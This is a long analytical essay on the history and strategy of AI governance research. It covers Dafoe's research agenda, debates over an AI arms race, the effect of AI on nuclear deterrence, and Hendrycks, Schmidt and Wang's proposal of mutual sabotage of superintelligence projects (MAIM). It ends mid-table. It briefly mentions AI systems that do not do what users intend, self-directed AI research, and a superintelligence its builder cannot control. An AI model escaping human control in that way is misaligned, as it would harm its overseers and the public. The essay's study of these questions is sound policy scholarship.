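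The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had long studied armaments, and its researcher Vincent Boulanin had been mapping autonomy in weapons since 2016. With funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, SIPRI published three volumes on AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020, covering the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia. Writers from Russia, China, India and Pakistan contributed, giving SIPRI's work a range of national perspectives that Zwetsloot's syllabus lacked.

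| Person | Training or earlier career | Place in the field by 2019 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | FHI | Google DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | Science and technology policy | FHI, then OpenAI | Left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Engineering, then the politics of technology | FHI | OpenAI, then the British government's AI institute |
| Gregory Allen | Public policy and business | Belfer report | Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
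| Michael Horowitz | Political science | University of Pennsylvania and CNAS | Pentagon, 2022–2025 |
| Jason Matheny | Applied economics | IARPA, then CSET | White House, then president of RAND |
| Ben Buchanan | War studies | CSET | White House adviser on AI |
| Helen Toner | Chemical engineering | Open Philanthropy, then CSET | Board of OpenAI, 2021–2023 |

Most of the researchers who joined the American government came from the Washington institutions, while the Oxford researchers tended to join AI labs. As a result, the field's two branches influenced different people.

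### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out the first full list of questions for the new field. He wrote a draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on August 27, 2018. His central question was which global rules and organizations would make advanced AI most likely to benefit people. He grouped nine topics into three parts. He compared the work to building a city, which requires understanding the price and strength of steel, the conflicts between developers and residents, and what a good city would look like.

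| Part | Topics | Pages | Fields he wanted to draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | What AI could do; measuring and forecasting progress; AI safety | 19 | AI, economic modeling, statistics, history of technology |
| AI politics | Domestic politics; international political economy; international security | 14 | Domestic politics, international relations, national security |
| Ideal governance | Values; institutions; positive visions | 4 | Ethics, psychology, political science, economics |

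Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* puts most of its strategic questions in the section on international security, which takes up about seven of the 37 pages. In it, he asked when governments might take control of AI research, what makes a race dangerous, and how rivals could avoid or leave one. He also sketched four kinds of international body, from an agency that only sets safety standards to one that would run the most dangerous development itself, modeled on the authority that American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

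He also listed six conditions that make cooperation more likely: both sides see much to gain, they trust each other, they agree on what an agreement should say, they can easily check compliance, a cheater would gain little before the others could react, and the temptation to cheat is otherwise low. He thought AI did badly on the last four, although technical research might make checking easier and cheating less dangerous. He was more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were cooperative compared with earlier arms races. That judgment did not hold up well, since by October 2022 the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

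Much of the rest has no counterpart in nuclear strategy. Dafoe borrowed the production function from economics and asked how much safety a given amount of computing power, money, talent and testing time would produce. If safety adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of a system, he suggested, the problem is easy. If it adds 10 to 100 percent, the outcome depends on companies having good incentives. Beyond that, he compared the task to a moon landing without a test launch. The answer determines how much arms control is needed, because if safety adds little to the cost and small gains in performance are worth little, the world may manage without radical new institutions.

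Dafoe asked economists' questions about falling wages and dominant firms, and political theorists' questions about how to keep a powerful institution from becoming tyrannical. He suggested comparing AI with electrification and industrialization as well as the bomb. His slides from about the same time, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list fairness in hiring and lending alongside nuclear stability, and propose case studies of medical trials, the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER as well as nuclear diplomacy.

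### Did the recruits tilt the field?

Many of the field's founders came from political science and defense, which may have led it to see AI mainly as a contest between great powers. Some evidence supports this. Dafoe introduced international security in his overview with the words "potentially most importantly", and Zwetsloot's syllabus covered bargaining between states before anything about how companies behave. Several CSET researchers, including Buchanan, were working at the White House when it imposed the chip controls of 2022. They brought a view of AI as a strategic asset, though their presence does not show that they caused the policy, which had other advocates.

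There is a strong case that AI governance research at Oxford also drew on other disciplines. AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jan Leike, commented on the agenda alongside Danzig. Of the nine papers that the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement lists under AI governance, two are about nuclear history and one is the race model. The others include a legal scheme for sharing windfall profits from AI, a study of ethics requirements in AI research and a proposal for sharing information without giving up privacy. The institute chose its own highlights, so the list may overstate its breadth, but the two nuclear papers date from 2021 and 2022, after the years in which nuclear ideas supposedly dominated the field. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 Oxford report on China challenged common misconceptions about the country's rivalry with the United States.

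The reply is weaker on law. The agenda devotes less than a page to public opinion and regulation, mostly the former, and has no heading on liability, licensing or product standards, the tools that legislators in Brussels and in American states later turned to. The focus on extreme risk may explain this gap better than the recruits' training does. Dafoe addressed the agenda to people who put extreme stakes first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anyone who starts from the worst outcomes will soon consider war between nuclear powers, whatever they studied, as Bostrom, a philosopher, had by 2014.

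### What became of them

FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had been deteriorating for years, and in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, which left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames a slow bureaucracy, and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. This is only his side of the story, and the university gave little public explanation.

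The governance group had already left in 2021, when it became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI still does research and trains newcomers. CSER, CSET, CNAS and SIPRI are also still active. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Zwetsloot went on to lead the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in the American government.

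Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he described a small team that advises the company on norms, policy and regulation. He said the team's work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing extreme risks from its models. In 2018 he had asked how a race would put pressure on developers to be less cautious. He can now observe that pressure much more closely, though he is less free to publish what he learns.

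## The arms race framing of 2017 and its critics

Public talk of an AI arms race began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, reported that many experts feared the race had already started. She cited as evidence a Pentagon request for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in the 2017 budget.

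Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, had told the campaigners that they were too late because AI research and defense had been connected for so long. He also thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, such as software that finds an enemy's hidden missiles, because they do not attack anything themselves. Geist did not recommend speeding up the race. He wanted AI researchers to manage it by watching what militaries were developing, cultivating a security culture in their own field, and preparing informal talks between experts, known as Track II diplomacy, on which later arms control agreements could build.

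Two events in 2017 gave the phrase "arms race" a wider meaning. In July the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), observed that Putin's view had since become commonplace in the world's capitals. China's plan covered the whole economy, but journalists still used the military phrase. *Wired* ran a headline about a "New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran "The New Arms Race in AI" the following March.

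American officials did not all agree that an AI arms race was under way. Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary who wanted to spend more on AI, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the Air Force, had warned of a "digital arms race with China". The presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a Democratic debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

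### What two studies of the press found

For *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET tried to measure how common this language was. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as any kind of contest, including arms races, "Sputnik moments" and battles for talent. They then classified each use according to whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, urge a change or criticize the description itself.

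The number of articles using the arms race frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan and Putin's remark. Most uses were explanatory, though a growing share urged a change or criticized the frame. In the United States, those who most often used it to urge a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments.

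Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They found 125,567 articles mentioning AI in 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times and the "killer robots" frame 480 times. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the study's four frames. The competition frame again peaked in 2015 as a share of AI articles, then fell and leveled out. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the language hardened first in the foreign-policy press and that general-interest outlets then converged on it.

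The numbers only weakly support that story. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 uses, and articles with this frame mentioned Google more often than any other organization. The searches evidently caught a lot of ordinary business rivalry, and neither study reports separately how often journalists wrote about an arms race between states. The studies do suggest that the events of 2017 gave official backing to language that was already established.

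### Objections to the words

Several of the early critics came from AI governance itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talent and China announcing its ambitions. But they distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The narrative can lead developers to cut corners even when there is no race, by convincing them that a rival is close behind. This is plausible but hard to test, since the events that make people talk about a race also give developers other reasons to hurry.

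Later in 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reviewed a book by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google in China. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and using AI. The reviewers thought he overrated China's abilities. They worried that his book would feed zero-sum thinking, although Lee himself had warned against it.

Critics also objected that the American and Chinese AI industries were interdependent. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) gives examples. Lee's training institute in China drew on North American computer scientists, the Chinese search company Baidu belonged to an American-based consortium on safe AI, and Chinese and American researchers wrote papers together. The American and Soviet missile programs had no such ties. However, interdependence restrained the rivalry less than these critics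 hoped. In 2022, Washington used China's dependence on foreign technology to put pressure on it by restricting exports of advanced chips.

Other critics thought the label was too narrow. In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Elsa Kania agreed that the great powers were competing militarily. The Pentagon was already using algorithms in the fight against ISIS. But she wanted a broader description of what was at stake. Heather Roff, then at Cambridge, wrote in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". According to an introduction to her article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she considered the frame potentially dangerous as well as inaccurate. The introduction adds that most uses of AI are probably not military.

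### Testing the definition

Scharre went further than the other critics and checked AI against a scholarly definition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he took the definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. For Wallace, an arms race requires that

- two or more nations increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time;
- military rivalry drives the increase, rather than domestic forces;
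- the nations' foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other;
- their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions but thought they fail the first. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. Bloomberg Government identified $5 billion of American defense research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defense budget of over $700 billion.

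Wallace asked how fast spending was growing, while Scharre's figure shows how large it was. The conclusion still holds, because the Pentagon would need another $35 billion in a single year to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent. That is seven times the AI spending that Bloomberg Government had counted. Estimates of AI spending vary with what people count as AI, but even the $15 billion in Conn's article would be only about 2 percent of such a budget.

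Wallace's definition is more open to doubt. Scharre notes that some scholars define arms races without any numerical threshold. If mutual reaction is enough, as in Richardson's equations, two countries could have an arms race in cheap software without much effect on their budgets. To identify such a race, researchers would need to know whether each military buys AI because the other does, which they could not learn from total spending. They would also struggle to tell who was ahead, because AI has no obvious equivalent of warships or missiles to count. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are so many possible statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

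Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, and he described how it could end badly without an arms race. Each military could automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other's speed, until people could no longer control the fighting. He compared this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains.

Militaries in an arms race may skip tests to field their systems sooner. Scharre's example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The case shows that militaries cut testing when they are in a hurry, but it is only indirect evidence about racing because the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign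 rival. Scharre concluded that governments should avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race because the claim encourages others to take shortcuts.

### Races that turned out to be imaginary

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl asked how often governments misjudge whether they are in a race at all. In one famous Cold War case, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with a rapidly growing fleet of long-range bombers, but photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the gap did not exist.

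Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead to blackmail the world or strike first. They pushed for a crash program to catch up. In 1961 an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their dissent had little effect. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the program hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

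Their second case is the German atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who called for the Manhattan Project feared that the Nazis would build a bomb first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl think the Americans were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. But better intelligence might have delayed nuclear weapons, in which case the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets so early.

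They saw the same mistake in warnings of an "AI gap" with China, because in 2022 the United States and its allies still dominated chips, influential research and talent. They also cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who has argued that progress in AI is easy to fake, so a country might spend heavily trying to copy something its rival cannot do.

Belfield and Ruhl chose cases where the alarm was false. These cases show that governments make this error, but not how often. Governments also make the opposite error. American intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

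### The case for taking the race seriously

Some analysts think complacency is the greater danger. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist Graham Allison, who had worked on the subject with a leading technology executive, warned that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. He also thought the Chinese Communist Party regarded AI as essential to its survival. A country that wrongly dismisses such a warning could find its forces outmatched and might not catch up in time. But Allison shared some of the critics' worries, and he listed the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race among the questions that needed answers.

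Much of the disagreement is about which competition the term "arms race" refers to. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI as a whole but accept that competition in AI could include a military arms race. She lists Geist among those who accept this, along with a later work by Scharre, who had argued only that spending in 2021 did not yet amount to a race.

The pursuit of the most advanced systems is a third case. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by specialists who take that race as real but disagree about whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before such systems arrive. The American lead that Belfield and Ruhl found reassuring looks smaller now, at least in the quality of models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company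 DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

### The framing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, winning the AI race was official American policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. Democrats used similar language. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that if the United States fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere.

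People who agree that there is an AI race have used it to support opposing policies. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, cited the need to win in defending the sale of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used the race to argue for restricting sales. Babic and Wong (2026) accuse him of stoking an arms race narrative abroad while emphasizing safety at home. Companies and their lobbyists have also cited the race as a reason to stop American states from regulating AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign run through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

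The clearest support for the early critics comes from the Pentagon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to put AI into a range of military systems. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its users intend. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared this trade of safety for speed.

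Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" more than to the word "arms". They argue that AI has no finish line, and that a leader cannot stay far ahead because its knowledge spreads to competitors. Once o1 showed that reasoning models worked, competitors knew where to direct their effort. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs and train their own models on them. On this view, a lasting victory would require disabling the rival, by conquest or the threat of destruction, which politicians who talk about winning do not propose.

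The lack of a finish line is a good objection to comparing AI competition with the space race, but arms races never had one either. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technological leads last. A few countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips for decades, because these depend on factories and practical know-how. The main question is Bostrom's old one about self-improving AI, whether improvements get harder to find too quickly for a lead to keep growing. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hold the leader back.

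People who want AI to develop more slowly are divided about the arms race metaphor. The historian Niall Ferguson embraces it, and in June 2026 called the competition between the United States and China the most dangerous arms race in history. Arbel and Tokson want politicians to drop it, because it is hard to discuss slower development and international agreements while the only question is who comes first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for the country that does it. A state that gets ahead in an ordinary arms race is at least safer from its rival for a while, but one that gets ahead in AI may only be the first to build something it cannot control.

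None of the early critics seems to have publicly changed their position. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind Transformer's account of the industry's campaign. Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that he still sees no arms race in spending, since AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the American defense budget. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organization can use the technology.

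## Deterrence and strategic stability, from nuclear forces to AI projects

Scharre's "adoption competition" would be most dangerous if militaries adopted a reliable way to find another country's nuclear missiles. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers who applied deterrence theory to AI worked mostly on this possibility and asked whether AI would upset the nuclear balance. In 2025 the debate turned to whether rival states could deter each other from building the most powerful AI systems.

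### How AI could expose hidden missiles

Missiles eventually became so accurate that fixed launch silos were no longer a safe place to keep weapons. Nuclear powers therefore put many of their weapons on submarines or on launchers that travel by road or rail. These forces survive because the enemy doesn't know where they are.

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, tell it apart from decoys, combine that sighting with other intelligence, and get a weapon there before the launcher drives away. AI could speed up every step except the weapon's flight. In May and June 2017 RAND, an American research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy, held three workshops on this and related topics for nuclear specialists and AI researchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) reported the results and looked ahead to 2040.

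Suppose country A gets better at finding country B's launchers. A may not intend to attack, but B can't be sure. In a crisis, B's leaders may think they must use their missiles or lose them, and both sides then face the pressure to fire first that Schelling described. The more a surprise attack would destroy, the less suspicion it takes to set one off. In peacetime, B may build more missiles or prepare to launch at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. A can also use its advantage without firing. A threat to destroy B's missiles with conventional weapons is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war, so B may give way.

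Russia's behavior suggests that the fear alone can change what states build. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret it as insurance against an American first strike. Russia also returned to large silo-based missiles with several warheads each, which suit a first strike but are vulnerable to one. Russia may plan to launch them while an attack is still under way. American missile defenses also worried Moscow, so AI doesn't fully explain these choices.

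### Whether AI can do it

Finding a mobile launcher isn't enough to destroy it, because it can keep moving while the weapon is in the air. RAND calculated that with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three of the most powerful American submarine-launched warheads, or five smaller ones, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do it. Distance matters this much because, if the launcher can drive in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time it has had to move, so halving the flight time cuts the area to a quarter.

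An attacker would therefore have to base weapons near the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn saw this as an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and verify that they did. Without an agreement, the weapons' arrival might itself start the war, especially because the attacker would have only minutes to use them.

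AI is also easy to fool. Researchers had already shown that changing an image in ways people can't see could make software misclassify it. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track an enemy's missiles. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, because a state could disguise its launchers to exploit this weakness. Such disguises would restore the state's confidence that it could retaliate. But the same weakness could tempt an aggressor to attack if it believed it could trick the other side's warning system into ignoring incoming missiles.

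Submarines are a larger gap in the argument. Geist and Lohn mention that AI might bring a breakthrough in antisubmarine warfare, but their calculations cover only mobile launchers. Submarine hunters rely mostly on sound, and better software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. A state with submarines on patrol could still retaliate after losing every launcher on land. The argument is therefore strongest for states that rely heavily on mobile missiles, as Russia and China do.

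Geist and Lohn's main claim survives these doubts because it is about what governments believe. They compare tracking with missile defense, which fed an arms race even when the technology didn't work, and think a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. In 2020, after their three regional volumes, SIPRI's researchers similarly concluded that a state might feel that a rival's investment in AI threatened its second-strike capability, even if the investment had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. This part of the theory is hard to test because governments keep their fears about their own arsenals secret. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that included Geist, still list hiding versus finding among four military competitions that AI could reshape.

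The workshops also considered AI as an adviser to leaders in a crisis. Two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war, so such a system would have to learn from simulations and exercises. Some participants, apparently the younger ones, could imagine a leader accepting its advice, while others could not. Governments have since pledged to keep launch decisions under human control, but an adviser can influence a decision without making it. AI might also help by making early warning more reliable, which would make a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983 less likely. Participants agreed that the greatest danger would come just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its faults.

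Geist and Lohn left out the case in which machines come to surpass people in everything. They reasoned that the result would either save humanity or destroy it, and that nuclear strategy would hardly matter.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) started from the case that Geist and Lohn had left out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals and perhaps defeat their nuclear deterrents. They expected rivals to threaten to sabotage the project before that happened, and the threat to discourage everyone from trying.

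Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which any all-out attack would destroy both societies. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat of attack could work without a treaty.

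A state can threaten sabotage even if its own AI industry is weak. The threat rises through several stages:

1. Spies find out what a rival's project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade it, for instance by tampering with the training data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of its data centers.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

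Hendrycks and colleagues thought the fourth stage would probably be unnecessary, because the earlier ones are cheap and hard to defend against. To keep the arrangement stable, they wanted governments to make these stages clear to each other in advance and to build data centers far from cities. They also wanted rivals to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later added in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation.

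Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. This has a Cold War precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept each superpower's cities exposed. But Schelling wanted the weapons themselves to be safe from attack, so that neither side had to rush to use them. In MAIM, the AI project is the equivalent of the weapon.

### MAIM compared with mutual assured destruction

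| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the act | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes | Rivals must infer progress from chips, data centers, staff and espionage |
| Red line | A nuclear attack on the homeland; less clear for allies | Fully autonomous AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| Speed | Leaders may have minutes, but surviving forces can respond later | Sabotage must come before the project succeeds |
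| Certainty of the response | Hidden forces survive to retaliate | Sabotage may fail or only cause delay |
| Value of having more | Levels off once each side can destroy the other | May keep growing if AI improves itself |

Jason Ross Arnold described the difficulty of observing rivals' AI progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and a spy close enough to monitor a project could also steal from it. Arnold feared that a state might overlook a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only buying chips for an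 ordinary cloud service.

MAIM's premise makes the second mistake more likely. A calculating state strikes if the probability that its rival is close to superintelligence, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, exceeds the loss it expects from striking. If it thinks domination would be 20 times as bad as the conflict that sabotage might start, any probability above 5 percent is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this fear comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is largely true, but a government that prepares sabotage in advance expects to lose less by striking, so a lower probability is enough. The best defense of MAIM is that its early stages do less damage than a war, so a mistaken strike at those stages would also do less damage.

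MAIM's clearest red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Critics object that this is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works with vague lines. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But a rival can easily avoid that line because it has little to gain from approaching it. AI companies have more reason to approach a recursion, since they already use AI to help with research and each step toward doing without people makes commercial sense. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most leading AI companies are planning for one.

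David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier line leaves more time to respond but prohibits more ordinary research, so states would be more reluctant to accept it.

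The objection about certainty is the hardest to answer. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI project as it would by having the project sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage works nine times in ten. If the state loses only its project to sabotage, racing is worth 0.1, less the money spent, and may still be better than stopping. If the state also suffers damage worth 2, racing is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7. Nuclear deterrence works because the punishment is far worse than giving up the attack. MAIM needs its upper stages of escalation to make the punishment similarly severe, but those stages bring back the danger of war between nuclear powers.

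Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because it depends on preemption, whereas MAD depends on retaliation. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They argue that even if sabotage doesn't stop a determined rival, it can push the rival toward safer methods and make it spend money on protection, which slows it down. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that early sabotage tells a rival it has crossed a line, because a warning is of little use if nobody knows whom to negotiate with. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that Iran, unlike the United States and China, has no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

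The last row of the table matters most for how long the arrangement could last. Once a superpower could destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack, more warheads added little to its security, so it could accept limits. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead in AI, given that the United States and China are only months apart. If they are right, neither state has much reason to risk war by attacking the other's data centers. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a decisive lead is possible, the threat of sabotage is necessary, but the gains from a lead never stop growing, so both states have strong reasons to keep working in secret, which makes the threat harder to maintain.

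Other critics accept part of the idea. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, though changes might fix that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising way to slow rivals down but not to stop them permanently. It also warns that if companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missile attack would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that the first premise is true: China's leaders take the prospect of an American decisive advantage seriously. The rest of the argument depends on that premise, so the chance that the whole argument holds is at most about 70 percent.

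### The alternative of resilience

RAND researchers have drawn a different lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry hard to disrupt, so that a rival gains little by attacking it. The rideout strategy is closer than MAIM to Schelling's advice about protecting missiles.

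The two strategies conflict, because the protection that Frelinger and Mueller recommend is what Hendrycks and Khoja warn rivals might see as a bid for dominance. Which is better depends on how much the first state to build superintelligence would gain. If a latecomer could survive and catch up, resilience removes the reason for a panicked attack. If it could not, protecting the leader's data centers would do little to deter a rival that expects to lose, and the rival would need to attack sooner and harder.

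### From proposal to policy

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a prediction about what states will do anyway. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, so a government could practice much of MAIM without announcing a doctrine. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center, has publicly urged policymakers to implement the strategy.

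In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that most people did not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expected this to change, and noted that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD only after Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. Under MAIM, governments would threaten each other's companies before anyone had built the superintelligence they fear.

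## Offense, defense and AI, 2018–2020

Mutual sabotage can deter only if attacking an AI project is easier than protecting it. Strategists had long studied how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending, in cases such as fortresses, tanks and missiles, and called this the offense-defense balance. Allan Dafoe's Oxford group applied the idea to AI between 2018 and 2020. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe listed extreme first-strike advantages among the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because they might tempt a great power to start a preventive war.

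### Jervis's two variables

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that whether a state can make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The second is whether states can tell forces meant for protection from forces meant for attack.

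Jervis split the advantage of offense or defense into questions of cost and timing. On cost, he asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If it can spend less, each response is smaller than the move that provoked it, and an arms race dies down, as it does in Richardson's equations when fatigue outweighs fear. On timing, he asked whether a state does better to strike or to wait with the forces it already has, the problem Schelling had studied.

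The second variable matters because a fort cannot march. If defensive forces look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can buy only defenses and recognize one another by what they buy. An aggressor gives warning when it starts to acquire something else. Together the two variables produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
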